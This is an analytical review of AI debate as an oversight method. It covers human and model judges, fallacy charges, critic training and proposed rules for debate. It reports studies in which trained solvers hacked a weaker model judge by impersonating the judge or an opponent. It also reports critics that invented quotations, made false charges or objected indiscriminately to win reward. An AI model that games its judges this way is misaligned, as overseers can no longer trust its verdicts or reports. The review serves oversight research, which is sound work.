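Readers are partly justified in trusting unflagged text more, but less so when the detector's list leaves out many fallacies. Suppose that 20 of 100 arguments are fallacious, and that half of those contain a fallacy the detector covers. It catches 8 of these 10, misses the other 10 fallacious arguments, and wrongly flags 8 good arguments. Of the 84 unflagged arguments, 12 are fallacious, so the absence of a flag lowers the chance that an argument is fallacious only from 20% to about 14%.

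Even a perfect fallacy detector would leave some bad arguments unmarked. If model A invents an inspection report, its argument may have a false premise but no recognisable fallacy. An official used to relying on highlights could miss the false premise. A tool could reduce this risk by stating which faults it looked for and whether it checked any facts, although readers who ignore explanations may ignore that statement too.

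### Saying "I don't know"

When the official learns that the engineer's opinion is worthless, the right response is often to suspend judgement about the bridge. AI advice may make that harder. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people faced difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong.

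With access to AI, people almost stopped saying that they didn't know, whether they had to ask for the advice or it appeared on the screen automatically. They answered more questions than people without AI but were right only about a third as often, and their confidence nearly doubled. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the advice less and suspended judgement more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

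The drop in accuracy is weak evidence about AI advice in general, because the advice in these experiments was wrong by design. The loss of "I don't know" answers is more troubling for oversight, because people who had only bad advice had good reason to give that answer. Participants were answering questions rather than assessing arguments, so a fallacy label might not have the same effect. But the label "appeal to authority" does give the official something definite to act on, which in a two-sided debate usually means voting for model B.

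Designers can give people the option of doing more research instead of using an AI's verdict straight away. Participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, had this choice after seeing the AI's verdict on a claim. An official deciding whether to reopen a bridge to heavy lorries could likewise keep them off for another month and send somebody to inspect it.

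## Human judges of AI debates

A debater may mislead the official deliberately because its instructions or training push it to win, while an assistant with no stake in the verdict does so only by mistake. The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues tested whether misleading rhetoric wins people's votes and whether people notice it.

### Detective stories with one side rewritten

The experiment used four short mysteries from a puzzle website, including one in which a diamond necklace disappears during a dinner party. For each story, a language model wrote a debate in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times, first setting out facts, then making its accusation, then rebutting the other side. The judges never saw the stories, so they knew only what the debaters told them about each case.

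Liu and colleagues then had the model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways, leaving the other side's words unchanged. Including the four original debates, there were 68 debates in total. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and earned an extra 50 cents if they picked the culprit.

| Rewriting | What the rewritten side did | Shift in verdicts towards it | 95% confidence interval |
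|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacies | Used one of seven fallacies, such as a straw man or a false dilemma | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early interpretation as the yardstick for everything else | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Length | Added a further reason, with its own facts | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
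| All four together | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The pooled result is statistically significant, but none of the separate results is, and each of those rests on only 72 to 76 judges. Detecting a shift of 7.1 points would take about 190 judges with the fallacies on one side and 190 with them on the other, according to the sample-size formula given earlier. That is about five times as many as the experiment had. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that some mixture of these tactics sways people, but much weaker evidence that fallacies do.

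The pooled figure also includes one tactic, length, that isn't clearly a trick. The longer speeches contained an additional relevant reason, and a judge who gives it weight isn't obviously making a mistake. The other three estimates average 7.8 points, so leaving out length would not change the overall result much.

Before showing the rewritten debates to people, Liu and colleagues also tested them on six language models. They kept a debate only if it moved at least one model towards the rewritten side and moved none away, and otherwise generated it again. A fallacy committed by accident would probably sway judges less. But a debater trained to win would similarly try out arguments and keep the ones that work, so the selection may make the experiment more relevant to oversight.

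It is less certain how rewritten arguments compare with plain ones. The first speaker won 66.9% of judges' votes when that speaker's arguments were rewritten, and 49.7% when the second speaker's were. The 8.6-point effect is half of that gap. But the first speaker won 70.8% in the untouched debates, so rewriting the first speaker's arguments did not win any votes, and the whole effect seems to come from rewriting the second speaker's. Only 72 people judged untouched debates, with one such debate per story, so the 70.8% could easily be ten points off. I would not conclude that rhetoric helps only the side that speaks second.

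### What judges noticed

After voting, the judges said whether they had noticed any bias, which the questionnaire explained as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might sway a judge. Bias was reported by 55.2% of those who had read a rewritten debate and 48.6% of those who had read an untouched one. If reporting bias in a rewritten debate counts as a hit, these rates give a d′ of about 0.17, which is close to no discrimination. Some of the reports about untouched debates may have been fair, since a model had also written both sides of those debates to win. But judges who see bias in about half of all ordinary debates are already suspicious and don't know where to direct that suspicion.

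Only 30% of judges correctly identified the rewritten side, and only 11% also identified the type of rewriting. For fallacies, the figures were 24% and 8%. The 8% is hard to interpret because the answer option for fallacies was "Uses one selected reasoning shortcut as a recurring reasoning pattern," and a judge who had spotted a straw man might well not have recognised it in that description.

The earlier finding that judges who identified the rewritten side voted for it less often (48% of the time, against 63% for everyone else) would be good news for fallacy labels if recognition was what protected them. However, "everyone else" combines two very different groups, which can be separated using the other figures in the study:

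| What the judge reported after voting | Judges | Voted for the rewritten side | Voted for the real culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 133 | 53% | 48% |
| Bias, and identified the rewritten side | 88 | 48% | 52% |
| Bias, but did not identify the rewritten side | 76 | 80% | 57% |

Judges who noticed no bias voted for the rewritten side 53% of the time, only about six points more than those who correctly identified the bias. Most of the gap between judges who identified the bias and those who didn't comes from a third group, who reported bias but blamed the other side, blamed both or couldn't say which side was biased. Four in five of this group voted for the rewritten side.

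This fits the other explanation for the gap, that people see bias in whichever side they have already rejected. Among judges who reported bias, those who had voted against the rewritten side blamed that side 75% of the time, and those who had voted for it did so 41% of the time. The figures can't rule out that recognition also protected some people. A judge who recognized a false dilemma halfway through the debate, and voted against that side because of it, would be counted with one who disliked the conclusion and found fault with the reasoning later. But the small difference between the first two groups makes a large protective effect unlikely.

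If people do find fault mainly with the side they already reject, a fallacy label could strengthen whatever opinion a judge already holds. An official who doubts that the bridge is safe would readily accept "That is an appeal to authority", whether or not the engineer had inspected the bridge, while an official who thinks it is safe would dismiss the label. The experiment does not test this directly.

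Recognizing the rewritten side did not noticeably improve accuracy, either. Judges who identified it picked the culprit 52.3% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the other judges. The experiment could not have shown much benefit from discounting a manipulative speaker, because the rewritten side was right as often as it was wrong. A judge who detected every rewriting and always voted against it would have been right about half the time.

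Outside the experiment, that benefit depends on which debaters use manipulative tactics. If 80% of the debaters who used fallacies were defending a false answer, always voting against them would be right 80% of the time, even though it would still be an argument from fallacy. If honest debaters used fallacies just as often, perhaps because fallacies win votes, voting this way would not help judges. Liu and colleagues told the model which tactics to use, so their results do not show which side would choose them.

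Familiarity with the tactics didn't help. Judges who rated themselves as more familiar with the kind of bias in their debate were about as likely to vote for the rewritten side as those who rated themselves less familiar (odds ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.14). People may overrate their own familiarity, but the result fits the earlier evidence that lessons improve people's ability to name a fallacy more than their judgement about what to believe.

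A few judges came closer to alleging a fallacy themselves. In their written explanations, 19 people who had read rewritten debates pointed out a flaw in somebody's reasoning. Nine of them (47%) had voted for the rewritten side, compared with 64% of the 162 who mentioned neither a flaw nor a bias. With only 19 people, the difference could easily be chance.

### Judges who cited physical evidence

Judges whose explanations mainly cited physical evidence, such as marks on a carpet, were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% (86 of 186) for those who gave other main reasons, such as a suspect's opportunity or behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards certain types of evidence might help them.

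Much of the gap in accuracy between judges who cited physical evidence and those who cited something else comes from which story they read. Judges were right 72% of the time about a missing quarterback and 66% about a necklace, but only 51% about a stolen trophy and 29% about a missing briefcase. All but three of the judges who cited physical evidence had read about the quarterback or the necklace. About 70% of those who cited something else had read about the trophy or the briefcase.

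In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others (63% against 76%). In the necklace story, they did far better (85% against 25%). The physical evidence in that story was a set of dents that the thief's pointed heels had left in the bedroom carpet. The dents point to only one of the two suspects, so almost anyone who voted for the thief would give them as the reason. Because the judges wrote their explanations after voting, the higher score may not mean that considering the dents helped them reach the right answer.

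Relying on physical evidence also did not protect judges from rhetoric. Judges who did so voted for the rewritten side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who explained their verdict on a rewritten debate.

The differences between stories also complicate the finding that judges did better when the truthful side spoke first. Each story kept the same speaking order in all its versions, and the truthful side went first only in the quarterback and necklace stories, so the effect of order cannot be fully separated from the difficulty of the stories. There is some reason to think order mattered, because readers of the full stories on the puzzle website had found the trophy thief more easily than the necklace thief. But the generated debates may have made a poor case against the trophy thief.

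### Whether debate helps people at all

In debates with no deliberate manipulation, judges picked the culprit about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If this result were typical, it would hardly matter whether debaters named each other's fallacies, because judges would be learning almost nothing from the debates.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that more persuasive debaters improved judges' accuracy, while stronger consultants reduced it.

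Two more recent experiments measured people's beliefs before and after judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, with GPT-4o as the debaters. Its participants were 34 people who held mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. In both experiments, the consultant had to defend the side the researchers assigned.

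| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 92 people read a debate on the question they had to answer. Of these, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 of 80 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy raised people's average confidence by 16 points out of 100 but did not make them more accurate.

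The 16-point improvement after debate is partly due to those judges' low starting accuracy. At first they were right only 41% of the time, so answering again at random would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is higher, but with 92 people the difference from 50% is within the range of chance. The pattern of switches is more convincing, since people who were guessing again would have switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than 4 times in 92.

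Rahman and colleagues had much more data, with 448 sessions of each kind, though all of them came from the same 68 people. Judges were right more often after debate than after consultancy, by about ten percentage points. The advantage was 15 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was under 5 points and not statistically significant.

In their consultancy sessions, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and still agreed 63% of the time when it was wrong. Judges who started with the right answer and then met a consultant arguing for the wrong one kept the right answer in only 49% of sessions. A second debater gives such judges a reason to keep their correct answer. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

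### When the model is usually right

Debate can easily outperform a consultant that argues for a false answer half the time, because people who trust that consultant will be right only half the time. Real AI systems are right more often than that, and people know it. Recchia and colleagues therefore gave 192 people a model that was right on three of every four questions and told them it was correct most of the time. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Everyone could question the model freely before giving a final answer. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers, in effect a debate with one turn per side.

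The people who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so human oversight slightly reduced accuracy overall in this setting. People could have matched the model by always accepting its first answer.

When the model's own answer was wrong, which is the case oversight exists for, people who had seen both arguments were more accurate than people who hadn't. This analysis was exploratory, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

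Seeing both arguments seems to have made people defer less to the model whether it was right or wrong, rather than helping them pick out the better argument. Talking to the model multiplied the odds people gave its answer by about 5 if they had not seen both arguments, and by about 3 if they had. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that the arguments would also make people better at adjusting to whether the model was right, but found no significant evidence of this. In signal detection terms, a general drop in deference is a change in response bias, which helps when the model is wrong and hurts when it is right. People who saw both arguments also gave less accurate final probabilities, by a measure that penalises confident mistakes.

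Falsely accusing an argument of a fallacy might have the same effect as presenting a second argument, by making people less inclined to accept the first.

Some people did catch the model out by reasoning. In 72 conversations a participant reached the right answer although the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of these the model had simply changed its answer to the right one. But in 40 the participant drew contradictory statements out of the model, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. A contradiction is a fault that a judge can check on the page without knowing any law or medicine, which makes it a promising thing for a debater to point out. (The detective stories offer faint support. All nine judges who relied on an inconsistency picked the culprit, but all nine had read the easiest story.)

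In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people checked a model's long answers by searching online, some with guidance from the model on what to look for. Both groups became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong.

### Confidence and voting

Evidence conflicts on whether an overseer can get more accurate verdicts by using only those that judges feel sure of. Among the people who read debates for Carro and colleagues, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% for the roughly one quarter who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Among the detective-story judges, the most confident were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to vote for the rewritten side. This may be because rhetoric raises judges' confidence as well as winning their votes, so confidence stops being informative once a debater sets out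 to manipulate them. However, the two experiments differ in many other ways, including how hard the questions were.

Combining several judges looks more promising. Carro and colleagues grouped their judges into threes after the fact and counted the majority's answer, giving more weight to confident members. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges talk to each other first did not improve accuracy (63.0% before discussion, 62.2% after).

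Majority voting can cancel out mistakes that judges make for different reasons, but not a mistake they share. If most judges assume that "appeal to authority" names an error, a panel of three is more likely than a single judge to believe a false charge. For example, if each judge has a 60% chance of believing the charge and they vote independently, a majority will believe it 65% of the time.

### Did any debater name a fallacy?

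None of these four experiments varied whether a debater named a fallacy, so any claim about how naming fallacies in AI debates affects human judges is an inference from other evidence.

The experiments are far from testing whether naming fallacies helps or misleads judges, as the debaters' instructions show. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to analyse the opponent's reasoning critically, point out its flaws and answer any criticism of their own reasoning, but the prompt didn't mention fallacies. One debater in their experiment had to argue that the United States never restricted an existing market for supersonic flights in the 1970s, and wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The logic is fine, but the premise is false because Concorde existed, as the other debater pointed out. A fallacy label would not have helped the judge here, and "begging the question"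 might have led the judge to look for a logical error instead of a factual one.

The detective-story debaters also criticised each other, since the plan for every rebuttal required them to explain why the other side's case was too weak to establish guilt. These criticisms explained a flaw without naming a fallacy, but both sides made them in every debate, so their effect can't be measured either. More importantly, the debaters never saw each other's words. Each rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the opposing claim, and when Liu and colleagues inserted a fallacy into one side's speeches, they left the other side's speeches unchanged. As a result, when one debater used a straw man, the debater whose position it distorted never responded to it.

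In the study by Liu and colleagues, the opposing side had a turn to speak but could not respond to the rhetoric. The study therefore did not test their claim that rhetoric can influence judgements "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond", and the 7.1 points are an estimate of the effect of unchallenged fallacies. In a real debate the opponent would have a strong incentive to object, and the effect might shrink or disappear.

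If a fallacy moves verdicts by about 7 points, a correct charge that fully cancelled its effect would move them back by the same amount. A larger shift would mean that judges were penalizing the debater for the fallacy instead of just disregarding it, and so were committing the argument from fallacy. The best available estimate therefore suggests that naming fallacies correctly has a fairly modest benefit, although that estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to 18 points.

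A false charge has no such limit, because a good argument has no undeserved influence to cancel. Every vote the charge changes is changed for a bad reason. If the argument was the main support for a true answer, as the engineer's inspection is for model A, the charge could decide the debate. Judges who report bias in half of all untouched debates also seem likely to find an accusation of bad reasoning plausible.

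Rahman and colleagues' format offers one defence, because judges had a turn in each round and could question either debater. An official judging in this format could ask model B what is wrong with relying on this particular engineer. Model B would then have to give an objection to relying on her, which model A could contest in the next round, or repeat the name of the fallacy, which would show that it had no other objection.

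## What critic models learn from being rewarded, and rules for their charges

An official who questions model B may expose an unfounded charge in one debate. But model B trains on many thousands of debates, and what it learns from them depends on how judges respond to both false and correct charges, and on whether it is penalized when a charge fails.

### How verdicts train a critic

The loop has four steps:

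1. Model A gives an argument, and the critic either makes a charge or concedes that the argument is good.
2. The judge reads the exchange and accepts or rejects the argument.
3. The training program turns the verdict into a reward. In the simplest scheme, the critic gets 1 if the judge rejects the argument and 0 otherwise.
4. The program adjusts the critic so that whatever it did in its better-rewarded debates becomes more likely.

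The judges in the earlier example reject 60% of fallacious arguments and 30% of good ones when nobody makes a charge. Suppose again that a charge, whether correct or false, makes an argument seem 0.31 standard deviations worse.

| Model A's argument | Critic's average reward if it concedes | Average reward if it makes a charge |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Good | 0.30 | 0.42 |

In both rows, the critic earns more by making a charge, so training would push it to attack every argument. Its charges would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a judge could learn nothing from the fact that the critic had made a charge.

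Better judges weaken the critic's incentive to make false charges but don't remove it. If a false charge raised the rejection rate for good arguments from 30% to only 31%, the critic would still earn slightly more by making it. Conceding becomes the better choice only if false charges make judges more likely to accept the argument, or if the reward scheme penalizes false charges.

These figures are invented, and no published experiment appears to have trained a critic to name fallacies, so the claim that fallacy labels would spread this way is an inference. But researchers have trained critics to persuade a judge with other kinds of objection, and in one experiment the critic almost stopped conceding.

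### Critics that nobody had trained to win

Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that a model's criticism helps people find faults in summaries, and OpenAI's CriticGPT helped people find faults in computer code in 2024. Such critics can also report problems that don't exist, according to the review of this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that critics gain on the models they check as both improve.

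The experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows how often newer critics invent problems. A model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and the same model then acted as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Critic and task | Wrong solutions it disputed | Correct solutions it disputed | Share of its objections that were right |
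|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 78% | 1% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 49% | 3% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 73% | 5% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 47% | 4% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 63% | 16% | 67% |

All five critics missed faults more often than they invented them, but the invented faults could still look convincing. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the right answer to one puzzle, then misread a 6 in the solver's solution as a 7 and declared it illegal. When the solver quoted the line back, the critic repeated its claim. A Qwen critic traced a correct program by hand, left out the step that updates a counter, and concluded that the program printed the wrong number.

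Critics would probably make more mistakes with fallacies than with code, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, but trained annotators often disagree about whether an argument is fallacious.

The researchers also ran a shorter version in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening. In the three pairings of critic and judge where debate helped, the short and full versions led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, so nearly all the benefit came from the opening. The paper describes the opening in some places as a stance and in others as an argument with grounds for disagreeing, such as a counterexample, so the shorter version isn't a clean test of a charge without an explanation.

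Debate helped only where the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the three successful pairings, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the other two, judges checked less once a critic had spoken. gpt-oss-20B checked in 67% of reviewed verdicts when it saw only a solution, and in 16% when it also saw the critic's opening. In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program fails when its input is 0. The judge wrongly answered that the program had a special case for 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

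A judge like this treats criticism as testimony even when the criticism contains something to check, and a bare fallacy label is only testimony. However, the critics in the two unsuccessful pairings were also no better than their judges at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds mathematics problems, instead emphasises that the judge must reach a certain level of capability.

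### Judge hacking

Judge hacking occurs when a model learns to win a judge's approval without being right, and it can happen with no critic present. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when a judge model without access to the right answer marked their solutions correct. The table gives the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 150 training steps.

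| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 78% to 99% | 61% to 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 69% to 90% | 61% to 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% to 78% | 61% to 61% |

When Wang rewarded the same model for right answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, so the judges were the problem. The largest of these judges accepted a solution that adds 5, 8 and 28 correctly at every step until the last, where it gets 31 instead of 41. Across twelve combinations of model and judge, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be less deeply fooled (a correlation of −0.69).

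Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether adding a critic reduces reward hacking. They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one condition, the model only wrote solutions. In the other, it also played a critic that argued each solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver and critic split the reward in proportion to the votes. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

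Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or an opponent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept its gains. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already reported that training models to debate can make judges more accurate, but Kenton and colleagues looked at whether it also improves the solutions.

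The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and to raise only errors that changed the outcome. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, and a critic instructed to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way. By then roughly three quarters of the solutions had the right final answer, so most of the critic's objections were probably to solutions with right answers. Some of these objections were fair, because a solution can reach the right answer and still skip a step. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers, but a quibble that won one vote out of eight still earned an eighth of the reward.

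The judge mostly withstood this, except under two conditions. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, the critic easily swayed it by inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question.

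Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which a critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism even though the solutions became more accurate. This is direct evidence that rewarding a critic for winning can make it object indiscriminately, but there is no direct evidence that it would learn to use fallacy names, which rarely fit a calculation.

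A critic would probably learn to use fallacy labels in debates about policy or engineering if judges responded to them. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions. A critic that won once with a fallacy label could then reuse it in thousands of other debates.

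### How fallacies affect model judges

Models are likely to judge most training debates, and they can fall for fallacies too. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, built a test of this, called LoFa, from 1,952 factual questions. They first check that a model knows the answer and doesn't abandon it when somebody merely asserts a false one. They then present the model with up to three arguments for the false answer, using one of ten fallacies, and repeat the question after each.

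Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama model in the test, avoided the false answer only 29.4% of the time when the arguments used equivocation, and 57.0% of the time when they used straw men. On one set of questions, GPT-4 avoided the false answer only 39.2% of the time after appeals to authority, but DeepSeek-V3 averaged 90.4% across all ten fallacies. These models are old, and resistance improved with size among the Llama models, so current judges may do better.

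The arguments also contained invented facts, and a model may have changed its answer because of these rather than the faulty reasoning. Every argument supported a false answer, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score but be useless as a judge. Training a judge to do well on LoFa might make it reject good arguments too.

LoFa tests fallacious arguments but not fallacy charges. A correct charge of appeal to authority might help a judge that is swayed by invented experts, but a false charge might mislead it just as easily.

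### What a charge should contain

Debate designers could adopt rules to make false charges rarer or easier to spot. Nobody appears to have tested such rules on fallacy charges, but experiments on other kinds of criticism are relevant to several of them.

One rule is that the critic must quote the exact words it attacks. A program can then reject the charge if the quotation does not appear in the argument. This would have stopped the invented quotations in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, and probably the objection to a 7 that was really a 6. The rule would also make it harder to attack a distorted version of the argument. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a precedent in debates about short stories that the judge has not read, where debaters can show the judge "certified quotes" from the story. But those quotations support the debaters' own claims, and nobody seems to have compared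 charges with and without quotations.

A genuine quotation can still mislead if the critic leaves out the sentence that qualifies it. Some of the worst faults are omissions, which a critic can't quote. If model A never mentions that the engineer has not seen the bridge, the critic can only quote the sentence that relies on her and say what is missing.

So another rule is that the critic must state what support the argument lacks, in words that would make sense without the fallacy's name. It should say "She has never examined this bridge" rather than "That is an appeal to authority." The reason for this rule is that a judge can check a specific claim. In the coding debates, for instance, a critic argued that a program accepted some impossible inputs, and the judge built its own test case and confirmed the fault.

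Explanations need space, but the critic in the mathematics experiment exploited having no length limit. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and all three kept training stable. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and began using bold type. They acknowledge that a limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

The rule doesn't stop quibbling either, since every argument lacks some support. An opponent can always say that the engineer did not test the bridge in a gale. The critic should also have to say why the missing support matters to the conclusion. The instruction to raise only errors that change the outcome was meant to achieve this, but training overrode it, so such a rule probably needs to affect the reward as well as appear in the prompt.

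### Who speaks, and when

Of these rules, letting the accused side answer has been tested most directly, with mixed results. Kenton and colleagues found that when the solver could reply to the critic, the weakened judge's verdicts were more reliable and the solver became more accurate. The solver was then almost as accurate as it was with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, preliminary runs showed no advantage from replies. Further speeches also made no measurable difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

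Perhaps replies matter most when critics make many false charges and the judge believes them. The critics in the coding and puzzle debates, which weren't trained to win, seldom made false objections, so replies had little to correct. The trained critic facing a weak judge routinely bluffed. If so, designers shouldn't drop the right of reply just because it adds nothing in tests with untrained critics.

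Letting the solver reply to the critic has its own drawbacks. The solver learned to answer in capital letters and to accuse the critic. It also had the last word, which could help a dishonest solver as much as an honest one.

The judge could also rate the argument's strength and the probability that its conclusion is true before reading any charge. Comparing these ratings with later ones would show how far the charge changed the judge's view and help expose an argument from fallacy.

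This rule is a proposal with only indirect support. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that even the best model judges tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. When judges first wrote down their own criteria, their tendency to contradict themselves after two answers swapped places fell by 16.1%. But a judge can be consistently wrong, and criteria are not the same as a provisional verdict.

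A judge that has committed to a view may also be less likely to accept a correct charge. Asking a weak judge to think independently can backfire. The instructions in the coding debates required judges to verify each solution by building their own test, and one Qwen judge responded by reporting a nonexistent bug in a correct program that both debaters had accepted. Removing these instructions made that judge more accurate when it had no critic, but made a gpt-oss judge less accurate. Designers would have to try the rule on the judge they intend to use.

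### Making false charges costly

The table at the start of this section suggests that critics will overcharge unless false charges cost them something. Let g be what a charge adds to the critic's average reward, s the share of debates that somebody checks afterwards, and L the penalty for a charge that turns out to be false. If the critic thinks its charge has a probability q of being correct, it does better to make the charge when

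g > s × L × (1 − q).

With g at 0.12 and checks on 5% of debates, the penalty must exceed 2.4 times the reward for a full win to stop the critic from making charges it rates as certainly false. At 4.8 times the reward, the critic makes a charge only if its confidence is above 50%, and at 12 times, only if it is above 80%. A critic with 70% confidence that the bridge had a serious fault would therefore not report it under the higher penalty. Where missing a fault is more dangerous than raising a false alarm, as with bridges, designers should probably accept some false charges.

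Some evidence suggests that critics could meet such a standard. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for correctly stating whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The critic could tell good solutions from bad ones, so its indiscriminate objections in the main experiment came at least partly from the reward. They didn't test a penalty for false objections, but they did try allowing draws, which might have given the critic a safe alternative to attacking. In preliminary runs, this worked no better than having no critic.

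Penalizing false charges also requires knowing which charges are false. Mathematics problems come with answers, but even answer keys can be wrong. In the study of coding debates, models reviewed 1,140 tasks from a widely used programming test and found faults in 646 of them. One task's instructions implied a list of ten dates, while its test required nine. A penalty based on that test would have punished a critic for telling the truth. Fallacy charges have no answer key except what experts can agree on.

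One way to get an answer key is to plant arguments whose quality is already known. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that none caught were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took.

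The best system made 512 comments and caught 71 errors. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were wrong, which would have been difficult because the original papers had errors of their own. Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. Rewarding a critic only for catching planted errors would encourage it to comment on everything.

Planting good arguments in debates would measure how often a critic makes false charges. If a critic attacks 20 out of 100 good arguments, its true rate of false charges is probably between 13% and 29%. If it attacks none, the true rate could still be as high as 3% or 4%. Singh and colleagues and the Touché organisers have tested fallacy detectors on good arguments that resemble fallacies, but nobody appears to have planted such arguments in debates to measure or train a critic.

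The main difficulty is finding suitable arguments. The Finnish experiment showed that it is hard to write ones that all experts accept as good. A critic might also learn to recognise planted arguments by their style and behave well only with those. Taking the arguments from real debates, after experts have checked the facts, would make them harder to recognise.

### The bridge debate under these rules

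Before model B speaks, the official reads model A's argument that the bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries because the city's engineer says so. The argument raises the official's estimate of the probability that the bridge is safe from 0.5 to 0.82, and the official records both numbers.

Model B can no longer reply with only "That is an appeal to authority." It has to quote the sentence about the engineer and say what is missing. It might write, "Nothing here shows that she has examined this bridge, and if she hasn't, her opinion is not evidence of its condition." Model A then gets a turn to answer.

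Suppose model A produces last spring's inspection report. The official then has no reason to go below 0.82. But it would be wrong to penalise model B for asking, because model A had not yet shown that the engineer examined the bridge. Model B would deserve the penalty if it had claimed, "She has never examined this bridge." Under this rule, critics could ask for evidence freely and be penalised only for false assertions. A limit of one request per turn would keep model B from overwhelming the official with demands for documents.

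If model A has no report to produce, the official should go back to 0.5. An official who writes 0.3 instead can see from the earlier numbers that the drop below 0.5 is an argument from fallacy.

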